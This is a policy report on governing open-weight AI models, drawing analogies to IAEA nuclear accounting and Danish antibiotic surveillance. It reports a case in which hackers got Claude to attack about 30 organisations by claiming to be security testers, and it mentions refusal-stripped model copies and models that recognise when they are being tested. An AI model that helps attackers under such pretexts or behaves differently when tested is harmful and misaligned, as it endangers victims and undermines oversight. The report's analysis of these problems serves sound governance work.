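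How long a stage lasts matters as much as whether it exists. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Eleven days is enough time for outside testers to run standard benchmarks, but not for hospitals or water companies to fix the weaknesses a new model might find.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

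Some developers filter hazardous text out of the data before training, because users can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it never acquired. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models. In the studies they review, filtered models were far harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models whose developers had added protections after training, and they performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

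In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to dangerous biology out of the training data, trained models from scratch, and then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training. However, the models were small by today's standards, and a well-funded group with the right material could train them for longer.

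A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as in a document. Researchers also don't know in detail which training texts produce which abilities, so a filter may miss some harmful texts. And filtering is practical only for knowledge that useful work does not need. It is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against hacking, because a chatbot can be a good tutor without knowing how to make a pathogen spread more easily, but a programming assistant that knew nothing about security flaws would write unsafe code.

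Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it has worked less well. Tse and colleagues report that existing methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have recovered it with little effort.

### Testing open-weight models before release

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will underestimate the danger, because others can remove the protections. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a skilled, well-funded group could get a model to do after altering it. They sort models into three zones: a developer may publish a green model in full, should restrict a yellow one or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red one. They would also set lower danger thresholds for published models than for closed ones, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after it is published.

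The framework has some limits. Z.ai helped write the standards for judging its own products. The framework also leaves out the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. It acknowledges that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes every result less reliable.

OpenAI ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025. On questions about practical biology lab knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would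 add little to what people could already download, and it published them.

This comparison measures marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. It avoids blocking a model when an equally capable one is easily available, but each release raises the baseline for the next. If regulators accept any model that adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk, fifteen releases in a row at that limit more than double it. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each new model.

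Tests also have to be very accurate to prevent a catastrophe that a single user could cause. Suppose developers submit ten dangerous models over several years and a test has a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Most testing before release is voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. They propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. US lawmakers have considered compulsory rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

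### Proposals for a ban, and the case for openness

Some proposals would prohibit open release above a certain level of capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) divides models into three tiers and would keep only the top one closed, so that the public retains most of the benefits of open weights. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would go further by banning the most dangerous AI systems, whether open or closed. The bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (December 2026), would also require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable cyberattacks or help build weapons.

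A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would be easier to enforce domestically than a ban on misuse, because only a few organisations can train such models and anyone can see when weights are published. However, the ban would mostly restrict people who had done nothing wrong.

Open-weight models let a hospital process patient records without sending them to another company. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs, and scientists can examine its internal workings. Users also keep access if a supplier raises its prices or a government intervenes. A shutdown like that of Fable 5 in June 2026 could not cut off people who run a model on their own machines.

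Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter against restrictions, makes these points and adds that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are difficult to trace. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that open-weight models make more valuable, but OpenAI and Google, which earn much of their AI revenue from closed models, also signed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models can support more secure systems because anyone can examine them, but accepts as fair the criticism that they lack the protections of closed ones.

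The letter's main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience supports this for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. The argument is weaker for biology, because an open-weight model can help researchers design a vaccine but cannot manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people before an outbreak spreads.

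Most everyday benefits also do not depend on the latest model, so a limit on the top tier is much easier to justify than a ban on all open weights. A hospital or a translator can do a great deal with an open-weight model that is a year behind the frontier. Safety researchers would lose more from such a limit, because they need to study the strongest systems, and controlled access could replace only part of what they do now.

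Even a narrow ban would soon be out of date. *The open weight paradox* notes that published models have already surpassed the capabilities that the abandoned American export rule of January 2025 tried to restrict. A national ban on publication would also not cover foreign models. Uren opposes an American ban on foreign models but expects their supply to shrink anyway, because Beijing is reportedly considering export restrictions on its own companies' models and is unlikely to let them keep publishing powerful hacking tools that anyone can use.

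## Measuring use and harm

Surveillance, the regular collection of data on use or harm, shows regulators whether their rules are working. Nuclear inspectors try to account for every kilogram of dangerous material at every declared site. Antibiotic regulators can't follow every dose, so they combine sales totals, farm records and samples of bacteria.

Nuclear accounting works because the material is physical, hard to copy and kept in known places. Sampling suits cumulative harm, because a government mainly needs to know how large the total is and whether it is growing. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that one user could cause alone.

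### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards are international checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what material it has, and IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms describes a method much like a shop's stocktaking.

The operator divides a plant into areas and measures whatever enters or leaves each one. Staff measure the stock at the start of an accounting period, record every change, and measure the stock again at the end. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

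Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 520 kg. If staff find only 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Staff can count stored fuel assemblies one by one, so the gap between the recorded and actual amounts of nuclear material should be zero. Plants that process powders or liquids rarely get zero, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore compares the gap with the expected error, which has a standard deviation of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

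Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting items, weighing containers and sending samples to laboratories. They also compare one site's shipping records with the receiving site's records. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and some seals log each opening electronically. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". A dishonest operator might try to defeat the checks by using dummy fuel assemblies or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave.

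How closely inspectors watch a stock of nuclear material depends on how much of it could be enough for a bomb and how quickly someone could use it. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount with which it cannot rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Starting from spent fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

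Small percentage errors become a serious problem at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full capacity. An error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a yearly stocktake could miss the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs. More frequent stocktakes help because each covers less plutonium. A 1 per cent error on one month's output of about 670 kg would be less than 7 kg, although material still inside the pipes adds further uncertainty.

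Even a large loss can take months to find. In April 2005, staff at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant sent a camera into a sealed concrete cell after a discrepancy appeared in the accounts. A broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, probably over several months, though none of it had left the building.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, an average of about eleven days per site. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that inspectors concentrate on the most sensitive material and the quickest routes to a weapon.

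Checking what a state has declared is easier than proving that it has left nothing out. In 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states that had accepted its wider inspection powers. For another 61 states that had accepted those powers, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it had not finished looking for undeclared activities.

### Iran after inspectors lost access

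On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. This stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity of such material within a month, but by November 2025 it had not checked the stock for five months.

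Inspectors returned to several undamaged sites that autumn. Then Iran ended the agreement that had allowed the visits, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes the agency relying on commercial satellite images instead. These showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. By June 2026 the IAEA had no information about the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

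By November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

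Renewed access would not restore the lost record, so inspectors would have to measure everything again. If some uranium were missing, they would have to work out whether bombs had buried it or someone had removed it. But the IAEA at least knows which stock it has lost track of and how long the check is overdue. Regulators of a product spread among millions of users usually have no such list.

### Sales totals and farm records

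The simplest way to measure antibiotic use is to add up sales by manufacturers, wholesalers or pharmacies. Sales data are cheap to collect and cover most of the market but, like the American and European farm totals, they do not show who used a drug or why.

Denmark has collected much more detail since 2001 in a database called VetStat. Pharmacies, feed mills and vets must report the antibiotics they supply for farm animals. Each entry gives the date, product, amount, herd, type of disease and the animals' age group. *Reporting the national antimicrobial consumption in Danish pigs* (Dupont, Fertner and colleagues, 2016) analysed almost 1.9 million entries covering seven years and had to discard only 0.36 per cent for a missing or invalid age group.

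These records show where reducing antibiotic use would matter most. *Characterisation of antimicrobial usage in Danish pigs in 2020* (Moura, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 9.2 per cent of newly weaned pigs were receiving antibiotics on an average day, compared with less than 2 per cent of sows and of older pigs being fattened for slaughter. About three-quarters of the weaned pigs' doses were for gut problems, so better feed and vaccines at that age could prevent many treatments. Denmark also uses VetStat to enforce limits on individual farms under its Yellow Card scheme.

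VetStat still records purchases instead of doses. A farmer may store a drug or give it to animals other than the ones it was bought for, and the accuracy of the recorded disease depends on the person who fills in the form.

The EU now requires its members to collect data on antibiotic sales and on use by animal species. According to FVE, all 27 members, along with Iceland and Norway, supplied both for the first time for 2023. In 16 countries, vets were the only source of the use data. Many national systems were so new that the EMA did not publish quantities in its March 2025 report. It released its first EU-level analysis by species only in December 2026, a quarter of a century after VetStat began.

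### How the unit changes the trend

Officials can measure antibiotic use by weight, which ignores differences in potency, or by estimated daily doses. To estimate daily doses, Danish officials divide the amount sold by the dose per kilogram of body weight and by a standard weight for the animal.

For example, 3 kg of a drug with a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight provides 20,000 daily doses for weaned pigs, at a standard weight of 15 kg, but only 1,500 for sows, at 200 kg. This is why weaned pigs received 45 per cent of the antibiotics given to Danish pigs in 2020 by weight, but 81 per cent by daily doses.

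Dupont and colleagues calculated antibiotic use in Danish pigs between 2007 and 2013 in several ways, including these two, from the same purchase records. They showed that the choice of method can even reverse a trend.

| Method | Daily doses per pig in 2007 | Daily doses per pig in 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer government dose values, counting pigs slaughtered in Denmark | 13.0 | 15.9 | +22.2% |
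| Older VetStat dose values, counting all pigs produced | 10.6 | 9.4 | −10.9% |

The first method exaggerates the rise because it leaves out pigs that farmers exported alive. Their share grew from 18 to 34 per cent, and most left at about 30 kg, after the age when Danish pigs receive most of their antibiotics. The method therefore counts their antibiotics as if the pigs that stayed had received them.

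The older dose values have a different flaw. From 2011, some companies sold products labelled with a higher approved dose than otherwise identical competing products. The same amount of drug then counted as fewer daily doses, which made a farm's record look better, and these products became more popular. When Dupont and colleagues used dose values based on the active ingredient and counted all pigs produced, they found a fall of 1.6 per cent, so use per pig had probably changed little.

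### Samples of resistant bacteria

Laboratories test bacteria from patients, animals and food to track how far resistance has spread, because data on antibiotic use don't measure this. The WHO launched its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) in 2015 to combine national results. Its 2025 report drew on more than 23 million confirmed infections and estimated that one in six of those tested in 2023 was resistant. Almost half of the world's countries sent no data that year, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable figures.

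The choice of which patients to test can distort the measured rate of resistance. Suppose 1,000 people have an infection and 100 of them carry resistant bacteria. A clinic with little money treats everyone first and tests only those who do not recover. Treatment fails in 90 of the resistant cases and, for other reasons, in 90 of the remaining 900. The laboratory then receives 180 samples and finds that half are resistant, although the true figure among all 1,000 patients is 10 per cent.

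Random sampling avoids this problem. Danish researchers test *E. coli* from the guts of randomly chosen pigs at slaughter, and from fresh meat in shops. A random sample of 1,000 animals is enough to estimate a resistance rate of 10 per cent to within about two percentage points, whether the country has one million pigs or thirty million.

Routine samples can also reveal a danger nobody was looking for. Chinese researchers found the colistin-resistance gene after routine tests on farm animals showed rising resistance. Within weeks, Danish scientists searched genetic data they already held and found the gene in bacteria from a patient and from imported chicken, including samples from 2012.

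### Finding a few malicious users

A sample can measure a widespread problem, but to stop a particular person, an AI company has to find that person among all its customers. Suppose it has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people planning serious harm. Suppose also that an automated detector flags 99 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

The detector finds 990 of the 1,000 malicious accounts. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the nearly 100 million innocent accounts, or about 100,000, so only about one flagged account in a hundred is malicious. When misuse is common, a much larger share of the accounts flagged by the same detector is malicious.

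| Malicious accounts among 100 million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | about 99,900 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | about 99,000 | about 91% |

Nuclear inspectors rarely face this difficulty because they monitor few sites. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 1,300 sites would produce about one false alarm, and inspectors could visit that site and measure the material again.

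An AI company can have people review the flagged accounts. At ten minutes each, 101,000 accounts would take almost 17,000 hours, about a year's work for ten full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that once a year, but if the detector flagged as many new accounts every day, the company would need thousands of reviewers. Reviewers would also misjudge some accounts, since a security tester and a thief can make the same requests.

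The response to a flag should therefore depend on how reliable it is. Closing every flagged account would punish about a hundred innocent customers for each malicious one. Asking for identification or temporarily blocking the riskiest requests would do less damage. The company would still miss ten malicious accounts, which is a minor failing if each user commits a small fraud but could be disastrous if any of them is able to start an epidemic.

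Random checks do not solve this problem. A 1 per cent sample would contain about ten of the 1,000 malicious accounts. That is enough for the company to estimate that it had between 500 and 1,800 in total, but the other 990 or so could continue operating.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so outsiders can inspect those companies much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

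OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the AI safety organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's early work at Anthropic suggests inside access is useful. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration, and that Anthropic's August risk report had understated it. In a separate review, METR saw examples left out of the public version of the report, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

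Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of progress, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. The IAEA also keeps commercial and technical secrets, but its inspectors work under treaties, and a state that shuts them out breaks a legal obligation. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to inspection voluntarily. A law could make access compulsory, although Iran shows that a legal duty does not guarantee access.

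AI inspectors also can't detect the theft of a model by taking inventory, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original intact. They have to check who can access the weights and whether any unusually large file has left the network.

They could account for computing power more easily, because nobody can use the same hour on a chip twice. An auditor could multiply a company's chips by the hours they ran and compare the total with its records of training, research and service to customers. As at Rokkasho, the difficulty is that a small percentage of a large total is enough to be dangerous. At a company with a million chips, the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen thought achievable would be 60,000 chips, enough for two simultaneous 10²⁶-operation training runs of the kind described earlier.

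Inspection can cover developers of open-weight models just as well until they publish the weights. After that, inspectors can still see what the developer is training next, but not how other people use the published model.

### Logs from closed models

The logs of a closed model can include every request and answer, so they provide much more information than VetStat, which records nothing after the sale. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had described action against more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its rules.

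In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case that shows how useful the logs can be. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Investigators with only the victims' computers to examine might never have learned which model the attackers used or what they asked it to do.

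Misuse reports are a poor guide to trends, though. Each company decides which cases to publish and can count only the ones it detects, so misuse appears to rise when detection improves. The choice of unit matters as much here as it does in measuring antibiotic use in Danish pigs. If the number of malicious conversations doubles while total use quadruples, the rate of misuse halves. Regulators could require every operator to report both the count and the rate in a standard form, along with how it looked for misuse.

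Companies can also study large numbers of conversations without trying to identify anyone. *Clio*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, describes one method. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details, then software groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups that contain enough different users. One study covered a million conversations. The method also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself.

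For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic, without any researcher reading them. By mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work. A company could use the same method to estimate how often people ask for medical advice or help with a scam, much as Danish laboratories estimate antibiotic resistance from a sample of pigs.

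These methods reduce the loss of privacy but do not eliminate it. To investigate a flagged account, somebody usually has to read private conversations. Stored records can also reach people the user never expected to see them. In November 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it.

Deleting logs quickly protects users, and some business customers insist on it. But a company that deletes them can't search them for earlier cases when it learns of a new kind of misuse, the way the Danish scientists searched old data for the colistin gene. It could keep only flagged conversations for longer, though this would not help with dangers its detectors had missed.

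### Estimating the use of open-weight models

Open-weight models send no logs back to their developers, and download counts, the most obvious substitute, measure use badly. A hosting company may download a model once and run it for a million customers, while an automated test system may download the same file a thousand times without anyone using it. Downloads can show that one model is more popular than another, but not how many people use either or for what.

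Researchers can learn a little more about intentions from altered copies. Many people who modify a model publish the result on Hugging Face, name the original and advertise that they have removed its refusals. Researchers can count these versions and track how soon they appear after a release, but the count misses private copies, which are likely to include those of the most careful criminals.

Firms that run open-weight models for customers have logs. In late 2025 OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, published a study of about 100 trillion tokens of traffic. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of the traffic by the end of the period, and more than half of the open-weight traffic was role-play. The study is evidence of how people use these models, but its sample is far from random, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps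 records.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from harm that has already happened. Nuclear regulators also depend on incident reports for radioactive material outside the large, closely inspected sites. States voluntarily report thefts, losses and other incidents to the IAEA, which receives roughly 150 reports in a typical recent year. For AI, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that has published a model's weights may never discover the incident. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database fill part of the gap, but they draw mainly on news stories and so miss harms that journalists did not notice.

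Investigators can count evidence of some harms without knowing which model caused them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching could explain some of this increase, but hardly all of it.

Victims' reports can also give an early warning. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches caused by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to *Double Trouble*, an article published by Nippon.com in November 2026. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and Britain's cybersecurity agency noted a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

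The Japanese figures can't show how much of the increase AI caused, or whether the attackers used open-weight or closed models. One break-in at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers, and companies may discover and report a breach long after it happened. Regulators could learn more by asking every victim the same questions about the date and method of the attack and any AI tools investigators identified. They could also publish the number of separate attacks alongside the number of reports.

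Victims do not report every offence, so governments also need surveys. Only about one fraud in seven is reported to the authorities, according to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a random sample of people whether they have experienced fraud. A similar survey could ask every year about cloned voices, fake sexual images and other harms from AI. It would measure changes in common harms even if nobody knew which models were responsible, but it would not warn of rare attacks before they happened.

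## Benchmarks, feedback and professional norms

A government that knows how much antibiotic each farm uses or each doctor prescribes can tell farmers and doctors how they compare with their peers. Every treatment stays legal, but the heaviest users learn that their use is unusually high and that the government has noticed. Denmark has done this with pig farmers since 2010, and several countries have tried it with doctors, often by letter.

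### Denmark's Yellow Card

Danish officials send a pig farmer a Yellow Card when a herd's antibiotic use exceeds a legal threshold, which they first set at twice the average for pigs of that age group. The farmer must then get below the threshold within nine months. A farmer who fails must agree on a plan with a second vet, which may include vaccines or changes to the farm's management, and officials visit every quarter. The farmer pays for all of this. Officials can withdraw a card if a database error inflated the figure or the farmer had a good reason for high use, such as a major disease outbreak.

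The government has lowered the thresholds four times. The table gives them in daily doses per 100 pigs per day.

| Start of period | Sows and piglets | Weaned pigs | Older pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 5.2 | 28 | 8 |
| June 2013 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| November 2014 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 5.9 |
| April 2017 | 4.1 | 21.8 | 5.6 |
| January 2018 | 3.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 |

A farm with 2,000 weaned pigs could therefore use 560 doses a day in 2011 without getting a card, but only 404 in 2018.

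Lopes Antunes and Jensen (2020), in *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage*, followed more than 4,000 herds from 2010 to 2017. They grouped the herds by antimicrobial use in 2008 and 2009, then estimated each month whether a herd's use was rising or falling. In the weaned-pig herds that had used the most, use fell by about half between the second quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011. Use in older pigs fell similarly in the heaviest-using herds.

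Antibiotic use began to fall before anyone could receive a card. In the summer of 2010, officials wrote to farmers who were near or above the planned thresholds. The law followed in December, and the first cards went out in August 2011. A letter backed by a credible threat seems to have been enough to make many farmers cut their use.

The study can't prove that the scheme caused the fall, because the scheme covered every pig farm in the country and left none for comparison. Herds with unusually high use in 2008 and 2009 would probably have used somewhat less later anyway, as outbreaks ended. The letters also gave farmers a chance to correct errors in the database, which would lower recorded use without changing what the pigs received. Still, ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to have halved use in the months around the letters' arrival.

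Antibiotic use rose again between 2012 and 2014, partly because farms switched to products with higher approved doses, which let them use more without exceeding the threshold. Officials closed that loophole in 2014 and announced lower thresholds at about the same time. Use in the heaviest-using herds then fell again, especially among sows and older pigs, but the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Even after these changes, some farmers could keep using a lot of antibiotics without getting a card, because the scheme divides a farm's doses by the number of pigs on an official register. For many farms, that register greatly overstates the number of older pigs.

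A threshold also gives farmers well below it no reason to cut further. Average use rose slightly over the period in the herds that had used least.

### Dutch and British farms

The Netherlands set national targets for antibiotic sales and also compared farms with one another. The government aimed to cut antibiotic sales for farm animals by 50 per cent between 2009 and 2013, and by 70 per cent by 2015. In 2011 the Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Institute began setting benchmarks for individual farms. A farm whose use exceeds an "action threshold" has to work with its vet or an advisory team to reduce it. Every professional farmer must have a contract with one vet, and only vets may dispense antibiotics.

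Dutch sales of antibiotics for animals fell from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 217 tonnes in 2013, beating the first target. Sales then levelled off, and the country missed the second target. The decline later resumed. Use in animals was 77.4 per cent lower in 2022 than in 2009, according to *The development and application of performance indicators to assess veterinarians’ adherence* (Wayop, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2025). The reduction can't be attributed to the benchmarks alone, because the Netherlands introduced several measures at once.

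In 2019, 26 per cent of Dutch farms with weaned pigs still exceeded the limit of 20 daily doses per pig per year. That limit equals about 5.5 doses per 100 pigs per day, roughly a quarter of the Danish limit, though the two countries define a dose differently.

Resistance fell in the Netherlands after use did. Havelaar, Graveland and colleagues (2017), in *A summary index for antimicrobial resistance in food animals in the Netherlands*, combined test results for *E. coli* from randomly chosen chickens, pigs, veal calves and dairy cows. They asked doctors, microbiologists and other specialists to compare pairs of patients with different resistant infections and choose the one more likely to recover. The answers supplied a weight for each of four antibiotics:

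Index = 0.35 × ciprofloxacin + 0.35 × cefotaxime + 0.23 × ampicillin + 0.07 × tetracycline

Each drug's name stands for the percentage of samples resistant to it. If 10 per cent of samples resist ciprofloxacin, 2 per cent cefotaxime, 30 per cent ampicillin and 40 per cent tetracycline, the index is 13.9. A simple average would be 20.5, mostly because of tetracycline resistance, which matters least to patients.

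The index was significantly lower in 2014 than in 2009 for all four kinds of animal. The results for pigs and chickens are the most convincing, because researchers collected those samples at slaughter throughout. For veal calves, they switched from pooled samples taken on farms to individual samples taken at slaughterhouses in 2012, the year the index fell, so Havelaar and colleagues advise caution about the trends.

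Britain relied more on voluntary action. Livestock industries set their own targets through an alliance called RUMA and volunteer data on their antibiotic use. Pig farmers have a commercial reason to take part, because the Red Tractor food label, which many supermarkets look for, requires them to record their use. According to the government's *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights*, antibiotic sales for food animals fell from 36.0 milligrams per kilogram of livestock in 2014 to 15.6 in 2024. EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026) reports that they rose to 15.9 in 2025. FarmingUK notes that some livestock sectors used more that year because of disease outbreaks.

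Antibiotic resistance in British pigs and poultry fell for a decade and then rose slightly. In 2014–15, 57.7 per cent of *E. coli* samples from healthy animals were multidrug-resistant, meaning they resisted three or more classes of antibiotic. The share fell to 26.6 per cent in 2023–24 and rose to 29.0 per cent in 2024–25. Britain's veterinary regulator warned that a single rise does not establish a new trend.

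Resistance to particular drugs has not always followed their use. Chicken farmers hardly use ciprofloxacin or related drugs, yet the share of chicken samples with resistant *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, rose from 43.6 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2024. In pigs, however, resistance to neomycin rose along with use. Farmers more than tripled their use of neomycin's class of antibiotics between 2015 and 2024, and the share of resistant *E. coli* from sick pigs rose from 3.9 per cent in 2014 to 14 per cent in 2024. In 2016 and 2017 Denmark changed the Yellow Card so that some antibiotics count for more than others, which can discourage such shifts.

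The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) that the government had made progress on antibiotic use in animals but very little on resistant infections in people. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that resistance is still getting worse.

### Trials of feedback to doctors

The effects of feedback are easier to study in doctors than in Danish farmers because researchers can choose at random which doctors receive it. In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to family doctors in some of the practices that prescribed the most antibiotics, telling them that 80 per cent of practices in their area prescribed fewer. The letter also suggested giving patients self-care advice, offering prescriptions to use only if symptoms persisted, and discussing the matter with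 colleagues.

Michael Hallsworth and colleagues ran the trial, which covered about 1,500 practices. *Moving the mean with feedback* reports that over the next six months, practices that got the letter issued 127 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 people, compared with 131 in the others, a reduction of about 3 per cent. If the heaviest-prescribing fifth of practices write a quarter of all antibiotic prescriptions, a letter to all of them would cut the national total by less than 1 per cent. But a letter costs very little, and the Chief Medical Officer went on sending one every winter.

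Nobody knows which part of the letter worked. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* notes that the letter combined a comparison with peers, an eminent sender and practical advice. A similar letter cut prescribing by 12.3 per cent in an Australian trial. It included a bar chart and compared each doctor's prescribing with that of other doctors, whereas England collects figures only for whole practices.

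In *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices*, Gold, Sallis and colleagues (2022) used three trials in 1,851 English practices to test whether the chart explained the difference. Adding a chart to the usual letter had no effect on total prescribing. A new letter about broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria, did not reduce their share of prescriptions, even compared with sending no letter. Figures for each doctor may matter more than the letter's design, since a doctor can easily assume that colleagues are to blame for the practice's total.

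Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested blunter messages on 248 doctors and nurses in 47 practices in the United States. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of the trial, which covered colds, flu and other illnesses that antibiotics do not help. Every month or two, some participants got an email comparing them with the 10 per cent of their peers who prescribed least. For those outside that 10 per cent, the subject line included the words "You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." The designers avoided comparisons with the average because people who learn that they are better than average sometimes make less effort.

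After 18 months, the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic had fallen from 19.9 to 3.7 per cent where participants received the emails. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, so the emails accounted for only about five percentage points of the drop. Asking doctors to justify each needless prescription in a note that other doctors could read lowered the share by about seven points.

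The improvement in the control practices suggests that joining a study and taking its short training course changes how people prescribe. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a starker example from a small pilot of the same three measures, in which needless prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 per cent but none of the measures was significantly linked to the fall.

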